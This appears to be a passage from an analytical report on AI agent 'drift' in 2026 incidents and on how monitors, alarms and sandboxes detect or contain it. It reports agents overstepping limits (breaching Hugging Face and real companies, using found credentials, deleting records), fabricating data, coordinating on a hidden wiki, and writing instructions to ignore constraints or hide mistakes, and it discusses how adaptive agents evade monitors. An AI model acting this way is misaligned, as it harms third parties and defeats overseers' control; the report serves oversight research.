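The rates are much too high to apply to ordinary use, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. They kept a task only if trial models took a forbidden shortcut in at least two of eight attempts, which favoured tasks likely to tempt models. Some of the limits were unstated professional norms, so an agent could break a rule that nobody had given it. When people checked 20 of the tasks, they judged the permitted route workable in only 70%. The comparison between models is more useful than any single percentage, and it gives little reason to hope that drift will disappear as models get better at their work.

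### How rare drift would have to be

OpenAI's most encouraging result didn't require any retraining. In preliminary tests, it found that its production set-up could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure outside its task to less than 1% of the baseline. OpenAI credits the Codex set-up in one passage and the ChatGPT set-up in another, so it isn't clear whether it tested one or both. The word "could" also suggests that the figure is a best case, not an average.

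Whether a hundredfold reduction in drift is enough depends on the baseline rate and the number of runs. Suppose that 5% of agents would otherwise drift, or 500 in 10,000 runs. A hundredfold cut lowers the rate to 0.05%, which still leaves 5 drifting agents on average. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one agent drifts is over 99%. To get that chance below 10%, the developer would need a drift rate of about one in 95,000. A figure of 10,000 runs is realistic, since OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands in July.

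Reducing the number of drifting agents from 500 to five will usually prevent much of the harm, but it may not if the five share storage with other agents. One agent started the main message board in July, and about 1,200 came to use it. If one of the five leaves instructions that draw in 500 others, the total is 505, which is no better than the original 500 that drifted separately.

The total number of agents that drift depends on R, the average number of further agents that each drifting agent draws in. If R is below 1, five initial cases lead to about 5/(1 − R) in total, which is 10 agents when R is 0.5 and 50 when it is 0.9. If R is above 1, the number can keep growing until few agents are left to recruit. Training could reduce both the number of initial cases and R, if it taught agents to ignore requests from peers without authority. Removing the shared storage would also lower R, without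 relying on every agent to refuse.

Even if some drift will always remain, making it rarer leaves fewer real alerts to investigate. If each takes half an hour, going from 500 cases to 5 cuts the work from 250 hours to two and a half. Staff would then have time to investigate each one properly, and would be less likely to dismiss strange behaviour as normal for the test, as they may have done in June. The saving is smaller if most alerts are false, since better training doesn't necessarily make false alarms rarer.

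### METR's call for root-cause investigations

Developers can prevent drift reliably only if they know what causes it, and most of the explanations for what happened in July come from OpenAI's review of its own training. METR, which had two staff members working on the outside investigation, wants companies to record agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst incidents in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in May in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These agents came from several major developers, so the problem isn't specific to OpenAI.

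METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned remedies would address the cause. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would need access to more than records of what happened, because they would have to run the models in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases.

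METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. These could help settle the question that OpenAI's rising rates leave open. If a model trained without the rewarded shortcuts no longer probed its surroundings, the case against those rewards would be much stronger. If it still probed them, OpenAI might be fixing the wrong part of its training.

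The July investigation fell well short of this. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to examine how the behaviour arose in training or how to address it. They also couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. Locking the model away made sense for safety, but it also prevented anyone from checking whether a proposed cause reproduced the behaviour.

After cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models, Anthropic agreed to an initial eight-week investigation by METR. Anthropic's own investigation found two recurring problems: Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Only the second problem resembles what OpenAI found. A model that mistakes the real internet for a simulation may need training to recognise where it is, and rewarding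 it for stopping at an impossible task might do little to help.

METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner through narrower inquiries. A company that wants to resume training will find it hard to wait that long. But if it restarts before it knows the cause, it relies on its monitors and limits to deal with the same behaviour again, as OpenAI did when it restarted its tests on 7 July.

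## Whether the start of drift can be recognised in time

Even the best-built monitor is limited in how early it can catch drift. One odd action may be chance, so a monitor usually needs several to distinguish drift from ordinary variation, and the agent keeps working in the meantime.

Statisticians studied this problem in factories long before AI agents existed. In 1954 E. S. Page published a method for detecting when a production process had begun to turn out worse goods. The method keeps a running score. Each observation raises the score if it is more likely after a change than before one, and lowers it otherwise. The score never drops below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches a threshold.

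### The shortest possible delay

In 1971 Gary Lorden worked out how quickly any method of this kind can react. When false alarms are rare, the shortest average delay that a method can guarantee is roughly

delay = ln(γ)/D

Here γ is the average number of observations between false alarms. D measures how far behaviour has changed, as the average amount of evidence for the change that each new observation supplies (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). Page's method comes close to this limit.

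Suppose that 1% of a coding agent's actions normally contact a server it hasn't used before, and that after it drifts, 22% do. D is then about 0.5. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 actions, ln(γ) is about 9.2 and the shortest average delay is about 18 actions. If drift raises the share only to 5.5%, D is about 0.05 and the delay is about 184 actions. At 600 actions an hour, these delays last about 2 minutes and 18 minutes.

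With the larger change, Page's method adds about 3.1 to the score for each contact with a new server and subtracts about 0.24 for any other action. The threshold is 9.2, so contacting three new servers in a row sets off the alarm. Thirteen ordinary actions offset the increase from one new server.

At one false alarm per 10,000 actions, 1,200 agents working at this speed would raise one every 50 seconds. To get only one a day from all of them together, the operator has to raise γ to about 17 million. The delays then grow to about 33 and 333 actions, or 3 and 33 minutes. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of γ, it less than doubles even though false alarms become more than 1,700 times rarer, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to rely on fast detection.

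Limits on access also make detection faster. Suppose the agent works under an allowlist and normally tries to contact a new server in only one of every million actions. A single attempt is then enough to raise an alarm. If the agent drifts and makes such attempts in 5.5% of its actions, the first will come after about 18 actions on average. The monitor needed 184 actions to detect the same drift when contacting new servers was a normal part of the work.

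### Why agents don't fit the formula

The formula assumes that behaviour changes suddenly from one fixed pattern to another. An agent may instead change gradually, and the early part of a gradual change gives very little evidence, because D is roughly proportional to the square of the change when the change is small.

Suppose the agent's behaviour shifts steadily and D reaches 0.5 only after 1,000 actions. After t actions, D is about 0.5 × (t/1,000)². The accumulated evidence then reaches 9.2 after about 380 actions, or 38 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for a sudden change of the same final size. Even the 38-minute figure assumes a monitor designed with the course of the drift known in advance. But an agent that has changed only slightly will often have done little harm, so a late alarm may not matter much.

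An agent can also react to what defenders do. The agents in July changed routes whenever Hugging Face closed one, so a monitor that had learned to recognise one route could have seen its score fall back to zero while the attack continued. Lorden's result covers the worst moment for a change to begin, but it assumes a process that doesn't respond to being watched. If an agent does respond, its measured behaviour may stay close to normal. D is then close to zero, and the formula gives no useful limit on the delay.

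Normal behaviour isn't fixed either. A coding agent that has finished reading files and started running tests behaves very differently from an hour earlier, and a new version of the underlying model can change all of its behaviour at once. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for banks, recommends suspending an agent whenever the provider changes its model, until staff have measured its normal behaviour again. This is safe but inconvenient, because the provider decides when the model changes and therefore when the agent is suspended.

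D also depends on what the monitor measures. Ordinary software faults tend to have explicit symptoms, such as a crash or an error code. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that failures in systems built on language models are harder to recognise because they depend so much on context. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination. Each transfer looks normal, but together they suggest that someone is splitting up a payment to stay below a reporting limit. A monitor that checks only the size of each transfer has a D of zero and will never detect the pattern. One that counts transfers per destination might detect it by the third transfer.

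Some drift doesn't produce a series of observations. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database did it with one request, so there was no pattern to detect.

### How false alarms add up when drift is rare

Because most sessions involve no drift, even a good monitor's alerts are hard to use. Suppose an operator runs a million agent sessions and 100 of them drift. A monitor that catches 90% of drifting sessions raises 90 real alerts. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 sessions, it raises 9,999 false alerts.

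The table compares this invented monitor with some alternatives, and assumes that staff spend half an hour on each alert.

| Drift caught | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | All alerts | Share that are real | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 10,089 | 0.9% | 5,045 hours |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 10,098 | 1.0% | 5,049 hours |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,090 | 8% | 545 hours |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 190 | 47% | 95 hours |

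Cutting false alarms a hundredfold reduces the work of reviewing alerts from almost three years of one person's time to less than three weeks, whereas raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% hardly changes it. Developers who publish only the share of bad behaviour that their monitor catches leave out the false-alarm rate, which determines whether reviewers can keep up with the alerts.

People also adapt to false alarms. If 111 of every 112 alerts are false, a reviewer who dismisses all of them is right more than 99% of the time. Anthropic describes something similar among its own staff, who see many of their coding agent's commands before they run. It considers this review weak, probably because almost none of what people check is malicious and they have become less careful. Most staff also let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking.

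A second check can remove many false alarms. If another model reviewed every alert in the first row of the table, keeping 90% of the real ones and discarding 90% of the false ones, staff would receive about 1,081 alerts, of which 81 would be real. This would save about 4,500 hours but miss nine more drifting sessions. The saving would be smaller if the two models tended to make the same mistakes.

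### Published detection rates for Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said its monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic runs containing subtle attacks and 98–100% on three smaller sets.

This is a good result, but it covers only the first step. The monitor, which ran on the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, raised around 10,000 alerts a week from Anthropic's internal use of its coding agent. A second model removed common false positives, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. A researcher then reviewed the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week. Anthropic had not tested the second model. If that model kept 80% of the real cases the monitor flagged, the first two steps together would catch about 73% of all real cases.

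The monitor also didn't check every action. For more than 90% of employees, it ran on at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands, though each time it read the whole session up to that point. If those checks fall at random, a session with 50 such actions has more than a 99% chance of at least one check, but a session with five has only a 41% chance, so the monitor would often miss drift in short sessions.

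The published rate also does not show how long detection took. Anthropic calls this monitoring "offline", meaning that it examines sessions outside the live run, so a case could count as caught long after the agent had finished. That is acceptable for finding out whether a model tends to misbehave, which was the purpose of Anthropic's report, but an operator who wants to stop an agent mid-run needs to know how many actions the agent takes before the alert.

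Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* gives a much lower figure, reporting that Anthropic's monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour. The test it describes used 40 simulated attacks with ten trials each. The monitor caught eight attacks in every trial, 12 in some trials and 20 in none. The average detection rate per trial was therefore between 23% and 47%, so "50%" probably means the share of attacks caught at least once.

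This must be a different test from the one with 187 runs. The two figures may also come from different versions of Anthropic's report, which was revised; METR (2026) reviewed versions from 11 February and 3 March and expected the public text to change. A monitor's detection rate depends heavily on how difficult the test is. For drift, the most useful test cases would probably be real runs in which an agent strayed on its own, but people or models had deliberately written almost all of the bad behaviour in these evaluations.

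### Studies of drift detection from 2026

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, based on 847 simulated workflows in which groups of agents handled tasks such as financial analysis and database work. In the middle half of cases, it became detectable between interactions 52 and 114. Rath combined 12 measures, including which tools the agents chose and how often they agreed with each other, into an index where 1 means perfectly stable behaviour, and counted drift as detectable once the index fell below 0.85.

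The design of the index may explain part of this result. Rath calculates it over 50 interactions at a time, so it could hardly have registered drift much before the fiftieth. His proposed alarm is also stricter than the 0.85 threshold he used for the median, since it requires the index to stay below 0.75 for three windows in a row. The index fell by about 0.08 per 50 interactions early in the simulation. At that rate, it would take roughly another 60 interactions to fall from 0.85 to 0.75, so the alarm would go off at around 135 interactions or later.

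His definition of drift is also broad. It covers an agent becoming wordier or slowly changing the tone of its reports, which is closer to declining quality than to exceeding its limits. An operator probably wouldn't stop an agent for either change.

The larger problem is that no real agent produced these data. Rath says so in the abstract, but his limitations section refers to data from financial services and observation periods of up to 18 months, as if he had watched real systems. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that Rath simulated his workflows, yet they cite his median as "observed data" to support their claim that agents without adaptive controls will break some constraint within hundreds of operations. Their own method compares an agent's recent tool calls and transaction outcomes with its usual ones, using the same measure of divergence as Lorden's formula. They leave testing it empirically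 to later work.

Narayanan and Nagaraj use two thresholds to limit the disruption from false alarms. Their monitor turns an agent's chain of thought into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far the average of the last 100 runs has moved from an approved baseline. If the distance passes the lower threshold, a person reviews a sample of the reasoning while the agent keeps working. If the distance passes 1.5 times that threshold, or the review stays open too long, the system quarantines the agent and blocks every agent that depends on its output.

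This design is sensible because weak evidence should lead to a review, which is much less disruptive than a shutdown. The test used 17 simulated agents, with artificial numbers in place of real reasoning. The system quarantined all seven agents that drifted, and all ten normal agents stayed within bounds.

However, the simulated drift was large, between 3.3 and 8.3 times the lower threshold, so no agent landed in the range that calls for human review. The simulation therefore didn't test that range, which is what makes the rule attractive. It also didn't measure how long detection takes, and averaging over 100 runs could make the monitor slow. An agent that handles ten cases a day would take ten days to replace all the runs in that average. A large change would show up sooner, but a small one might take most of the ten days.

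Their most practical finding is that the threshold should be set using the same sample sizes the monitor will compare. A common approach splits the 500 baseline runs into two halves and measures how much the halves differ by chance. But the monitor compares all 500 baseline runs with only 100 recent ones, and because the smaller sample is noisier, chance differences are about 50% larger than the threshold allows for. In the simulation, this mistake led the monitor to flag about 90% of the normal agents in the highest-risk group, when the intended rate was 5%. Resampling with the correct sizes fixed the problem. An operator who made this mistake with real agents might conclude that drift was widespread, or that the monitor was useless.

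### What monitors can learn from written reasoning

Reading an agent's chain of thought has a large advantage over watching its actions, because an agent that writes about its plan before carrying it out may let a monitor raise the alert before onset. A prepared system could then block the first harmful action. The July agents often wrote openly about leaving their assigned tasks, so this could work in practice.

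Monitoring an agent's reasoning for drift works only if the agent writes down the reasoning that matters. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge research showing that a model's stated reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer. They therefore treat a shift in the reasoning as grounds for review, but don't take stable reasoning as proof that nothing has changed.

The risk depends partly on how much a model can work out without writing anything down. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 without a chain of thought solved about half of the mathematics problems that take a person around three minutes. If this carries over to other work, a similar model would have to write down at least part of a plan that takes a person hours to work out, and a monitor could read it. However, the result covers only mathematics, and models have improved since February. Some harmful actions, such as sending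 one email to the wrong person, also need too little thought for the model to have to write any of it down.

The text can also mislead. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), OpenAI described two cases in September 2026 involving the summaries that agents write so they can continue long jobs. An unreleased research model put unrelated instructions into 27 summaries, including instructions to disregard its usual constraints. During training, many copies of GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes from the user, for example by inventing missing historical data without saying so.

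These instructions were in readable language, so a monitor that checks summaries could catch them. A monitor that reads only the agent's final report to the user would find no sign that the data were invented. Operators who rely on written reasoning should therefore have monitors read the summaries too, especially since the next stage of the agent's work starts from them.

In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The admission is notable because OpenAI's plan for faster response depends on monitors, although a monitor can be useful long before the problem is solved.

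### The time it takes to trace drift to a memory

Recognising drift is harder when its cause lies in an earlier task. Many agents have a persistent memory of notes and past solutions that they consult in later work. If one note is misleading, the agent may drift each time it retrieves that note. Stopping a single run doesn't remove the note, so responders then need to find out which note caused the drift.

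The direct way to test whether a memory caused the drift is to rerun the task with that memory changed and see whether the behaviour changes. This gives strong evidence but takes time, because each suspect memory needs its own rerun. If an agent retrieved five memories and then worked for two hours, testing them one after another would take ten hours. Running the tests in parallel would be faster, as long as the operator can recreate the agent's environment five times without affecting real systems.

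*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does these reruns in advance and uses the results to train a smaller model, which estimates how risky each memory is before the agent acts on it. The system rewrites any memory that looks dangerous. On 100 tasks, it added 1.52 seconds per task, compared with 6 to 17 seconds for three other defences. Direct reruns were about 20 times slower, which would be roughly half a minute per task. About four-fifths of DriftGuard's time went on rewriting, so recognising the risky memories took around 0.3 seconds.

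DriftGuard was much less impressive at identifying which memories were harmful. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught between 48% and 73% of them, depending on the benchmark and the agent. For one agent on the hardest benchmark, about 4% of the memories were harmful, and DriftGuard caught 55% of those. Out of 1,000 memories, it would flag about 23 harmful ones and 96 harmless ones, so only about one flag in five would be correct. Harmful memories are presumably rarer in ordinary use, which would make the share of correct flags lower.

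A false alarm from DriftGuard does less harm than one that makes staff pause a run, because DriftGuard only rewrites a memory. But when Pan and colleagues lowered the threshold until it rewrote nearly every memory, the agents' success at their tasks collapsed.

The memories in these tests came from simulated attackers, so the tests measured protection against hijacking rather than drift. The time savings should carry over to drift, because a rerun takes the same time wherever the memory came from. The detection rates might not carry over, because DriftGuard was trained on examples of planted instructions, and a mistaken note that an agent wrote for itself may contain nothing as conspicuous. DriftGuard also checks memories one at a time, so it could miss two notes that are harmless separately but misleading together.

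### Alerts that people treat as a model fault

A correct alert still has to reach someone who sees it as a reason to stop the agent. In a case made public in September 2026, OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki, as a private message board for about two months. Fortune (2026) attributes the finding to independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*.

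In Willison's timeline, the agents began posting lists of links on 24 May. A moderator noticed the spam on 2 June and started to clean it up. On 16 June the activity increased sharply, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. It stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, but resumed briefly on 1 and 2 July.

A person noticed the activity after nine days, and most of the edits came at least two weeks after that. The moderator could delete pages but couldn't control the agents, and may not have known whose they were. The detection gap lasted until someone at OpenAI understood what was happening, but OpenAI didn't give that date in its public statement. Hugging Face also noticed the July break-in before OpenAI did. Outsiders can therefore be the first to see drift, and they need a quick way to identify and reach the operator.

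In a statement that Engadget prints in full, OpenAI explains that it handled the Hugging Face break-in with a traditional security response but regarded the wiki activity as misalignment, meaning that a model's behaviour differs from what its developers intend. OpenAI had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question and reported it in research publications. It thought the wiki case resembled examples it had already shared, so OpenAI didn't announce the case separately.

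This explanation concerns disclosure and doesn't establish that an alert went to the wrong team or that the classification delayed a shutdown. Still, the same distinction could easily cause delay inside a company. Security teams usually contain an incident first, while researchers who find a strange behaviour may want to watch it for longer to understand it. In June, OpenAI's staff let the run continue because they had traced an alert to a hacking test.

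Suppose 80% of a company's real alerts reach the security team, which stops the agent within half an hour. The other 20% go to a research queue that somebody reads once a week, so they wait three and a half days on average. The average delay across all alerts is about 17 hours. Doubling the security team's speed would cut that average by 12 minutes, while halving the share of alerts that go to the research queue would cut it by more than eight hours.

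Some incidents belong in both categories. IT-Online reports that one of the six cases OpenAI disclosed on 16 September began with a routine question about earnings in a California county. The model found an exposed key to an outside service and used it without authorisation. It still couldn't get the figures, so it made some up and presented them as data from the source the user had requested. A user who spotted the false numbers would probably report a wrong answer, and an answer-quality team might fix that without learning about the key.

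Staff also have to decide which strange behaviours to investigate. Anthropic says it is more likely to assign people to major problems than to rare failures with no clear path to catastrophe. This is a reasonable use of limited time, but the start of drift often looks like a rare and minor failure. Anthropic expects its investigations to catch blatant misalignment and accepts that they may miss subtler kinds. It has not measured how well the investigations work.

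OpenAI now has an internal process for reporting such problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). It will prioritise publishing new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. These criteria are good for research but would be poor for deciding which alerts to act on, because the return of a familiar behaviour may be the clearest sign that an earlier repair failed. OpenAI left the wiki case out of its announcements because the case seemed familiar, and a responder who dismissed an alert for the same reason would leave the agent running.

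Responders would do better to sort alerts by what the agent did. If it exceeded its limits by using a credential, writing to a system or contacting someone, the alert should go to people who can stop the agent, and researchers can work out the cause afterwards. The federal definition of a control incident is broadly consistent with this approach, though staff would still have to judge which actions are significant.

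## Whether limits hold in practice, and what they cost

Drift can take days or months to recognise, so people depend on limits to protect them in the meantime. The incidents of 2026 are a rough test of how well limits work. If an agent defeats a working limit, that is evidence against relying on limits. If somebody set the limit up wrongly, the incident mostly shows that operators need to check their limits. If the operator chose to have no limit, the incident is poor evidence about how well one would have worked.

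The July break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest case of limits failing, because OpenAI's agents used flaws that nobody knew about. Most other well-documented cases did not involve unknown flaws.

| Case | State of the limit | First action | Discovery | Who noticed | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Deliberately absent | 25 July | 28 July | The institute's security monitoring | 4 August |
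| Three breaches in Anthropic's tests | Misconfigured | April, for the earliest | 23–24 July | Anthropic, reviewing old runs | 30 July |
| A fourth breach in Anthropic's tests | Misconfigured | January | August | Anthropic, collecting records for METR | 9 September |
| Australian Medicare portal | Unclear | 18 June | August | OpenAI | 10 September, to the government |

The categories overlap. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Staff had made the error, but the agent still had to find and use it.

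### Open internet access in the UK tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

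Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) went outside the test's scope, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. These figures are poor estimates of how often each model drifts, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the out-of-scope actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and that agent left public offers to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used.

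In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code and used invented identities to press for its approval, but a maintainer rejected it. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox or attack its internal systems. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent with an open internet connection has little reason to attack the sandbox. The sandbox protected AISI but not people on the internet, whom the agents could reach and who had never agreed to take part in a test.

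AISI's response was much faster than its detection. The agents began acting outside their scope on 25 July, and a general security monitor flagged unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July. Staff started reviewing the activity within minutes and had ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. An instant response would have shortened the three-day window by only 1% or 2%. AISI is now introducing real-time monitoring of evaluations, which should help far more.

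The agents had left material on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so ending the runs did not fully contain their effects. AISI worked with GitHub to remove the material before publishing its report on 4 August.

The test's design also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the task's scope. But agents also went outside the scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

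AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. The incident is therefore evidence about choosing not to impose a limit. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

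### The connection that Anthropic thought was closed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic wrongly believed that Claude had no internet access. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of data. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environments. In six runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

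In the most serious breach, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials, gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data, and deleted records. In another case, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public package library. The library's security systems removed it within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it.

Anthropic started looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face break-in. It began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day, it had identified all three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

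This search of 141,006 runs missed the fourth incident, a serious breach that had happened in January, because it overlooked some runs with internet access. Anthropic found the incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so the agents had finished long before anyone discovered what they had done. The delay in discovery still mattered, because an organisation has no reason to change its credentials if it doesn't know somebody else has them. A live monitor would also have had hours to stop many of the runs, but Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the runs had ended.

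Anthropic had already tightened its own defences that spring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes computing clusters that block outbound traffic by default, fewer accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, and tighter workload isolation. Anthropic admits there that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had set stricter limits where it expected trouble, but the problem arose in a supplier's environment.

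Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's own sandboxes worked better. Automated monitors searched transcripts from its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox to reach outside resources. Models did use several misconfigurations, but they compromised nothing outside the sandbox. The evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic was checking its own systems and the searches that missed the January incident were also automated.

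In July, Anthropic described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It revised that view in September, concluding that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It still believes the incidents would not have happened in environments without internet access. That is hard to dispute, because the models left through an open connection. But the incidents don't show whether a working barrier would have held, because the models had no need to attack one.

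### How misconfigurations add up

The Meta and Google cases also arose in evaluations involving Irregular. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a Meta model hacked a real company during a safety test. Google's case is the breach by its Gemini model in May. The article describes the wider story as three breaches at three laboratories with one vendor, and attributes the problem to the evaluation supply chain rather than to four independent model failures.

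This is a reasonable explanation of how the agents got access, but not of why they used it as they did. A shared supplier can repeat one mistake for several customers, and each customer may assume the supplier has checked the set-up. But Irregular should not take all the blame, because Anthropic acknowledges that either side could have checked the internet connections before the tests began or reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

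Small error rates become a serious problem when a company has many environments. Suppose each of 200 test environments has a 1% chance of an accidental internet connection. If the errors are independent, there is about an 87% chance that at least one environment is connected. A check before each test that finds 95% of such errors would reduce this to about 10%. The check takes little effort, and Anthropic now asks its partners to verify isolation before every cyber evaluation.

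The incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents accessed the Medicare portal on 18 June, when some of the company's agents already had internet access that OpenAI had not intended. A limit therefore probably failed, but the date alone doesn't establish which one. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. OpenAI may have found the Medicare access through this review.

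### What a 70-day median measures

Manifold Security, which sells security products, has compiled a list of 59 incidents involving agents. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Disclosure is not the same as detection, and the better-documented cases show how much the timing of the two can differ.

| Case | First action to discovery | Discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
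| UK AI Security Institute's tests | 3 days | 7 days |
| Earliest of the three Anthropic breaches | 85–114 days | 6 days |
| Fourth Anthropic breach | 182–242 days | 9–39 days |
| Medicare portal | 44–74 days | 10–40 days, to the government |

The ranges allow for dates known only to the month. OpenAI knew about the Medicare access for at least 10 of the 84 days it took to notify the government. A better monitor would not have shortened that part of the delay. The people affected still need prompt disclosure, because they can't protect themselves from a breach they don't know about.

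The ledger's median delay might be higher or lower than the median for all incidents. Companies may not disclose minor incidents caught within minutes, which would push the ledger's median up. But recent incidents that take a long time to discover can't appear in the ledger yet, and some incidents will never appear, which would push it down. Manifold also benefits commercially if customers think delays are long, although that doesn't mean its count is wrong.

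### Limits written into the prompt

Operators can also set limits in the prompt, which takes almost no effort. In its tests, Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access but didn't limit where it could look for the hidden data. Claude turned out to have a connection, and no rule in the prompt prohibited using it. Anthropic now recommends writing an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than a claim about the environment that may be false.

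Anthropic later tested how well such a rule would have worked. It took the record of the Mythos 5 incident, inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and let the model continue from points near its harmful actions.

| Model turns since the reminder | Share of replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

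The reminder helped, but it lost more than half its effect within three turns, and the original run lasted 1,881 actions. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent actions made it more likely to continue the same way. The model was already on a harmful course in these replays, so the same rule might work better at the start of a task. Even so, the results make it hard to rely on written limits alone for long tasks.

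Anthropic also checked whether safeguards that block actions would have stopped the three main incidents. The filters in its released Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in its coding product's automatic mode would have blocked two. New monitors that can stop a run in progress also caught the behaviour reliably. Anthropic already knew what to look for, so these safeguards may do worse against unfamiliar behaviour. They are still stronger protection than an instruction in the prompt, because they work even when the model doesn't follow its instructions.

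### Internet access and realistic tests

Removing internet access would have prevented most of the harm in these tests, but it can make a test less informative. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of attacks with the internet and 40% without it, and its developer requires extra safeguards above 50%. An offline test would lead the developer to release the model without the safeguards it needs, which could expose many more people to harm than an online test would have.

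This objection is serious against a blanket ban but weaker against selective limits, because an agent can often have the tools it needs without being able to contact everyone on the internet. AISI's other evaluations already had such controls, and it is now building them into its simulated networks. Live monitoring need not lower the measured capability either, as long as it interrupts only runs that leave the permitted scope. AISI had reasons to switch off the developers' filters and allow some internet access, but it could have done both and still given the runs a dedicated monitor.

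Anthropic now makes isolation the default for cyber evaluations but allows exceptions. When an outside partner needs internet access to test an unreleased model, Anthropic will work with the partner to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. This condition seems sensible because, if they couldn't detect the problem, they would be relying on the model's restraint in a test meant to find out what the model can do.

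Tighter limits could also hide how models behave when they have a real opportunity to do harm. AISI says it exists to uncover such behaviour. But the people its agents contacted had not volunteered, and researchers can learn some of the same things from simulations. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

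Models may behave differently in simulations than in real use. In the replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true. They could behave better on the real internet, but they could also behave worse in situations that nobody thought to simulate, since Anthropic's pre-release tests had not anticipated the original incidents. Simulated tests are probably good enough to compare models, but they can't replace limits on the real system.

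Isolation also makes training harder, because an agent that customers will use on the web needs practice with websites, and saved pages don't respond as live sites do. OpenAI nevertheless chose isolation after its September incident. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and evaluating its frontier models. This is a considerable concession, since OpenAI had earlier accepted more exposure for the sake of usefulness. It suggests that the company expects to train capable models without live internet access.

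### Approvals that people grant without reading

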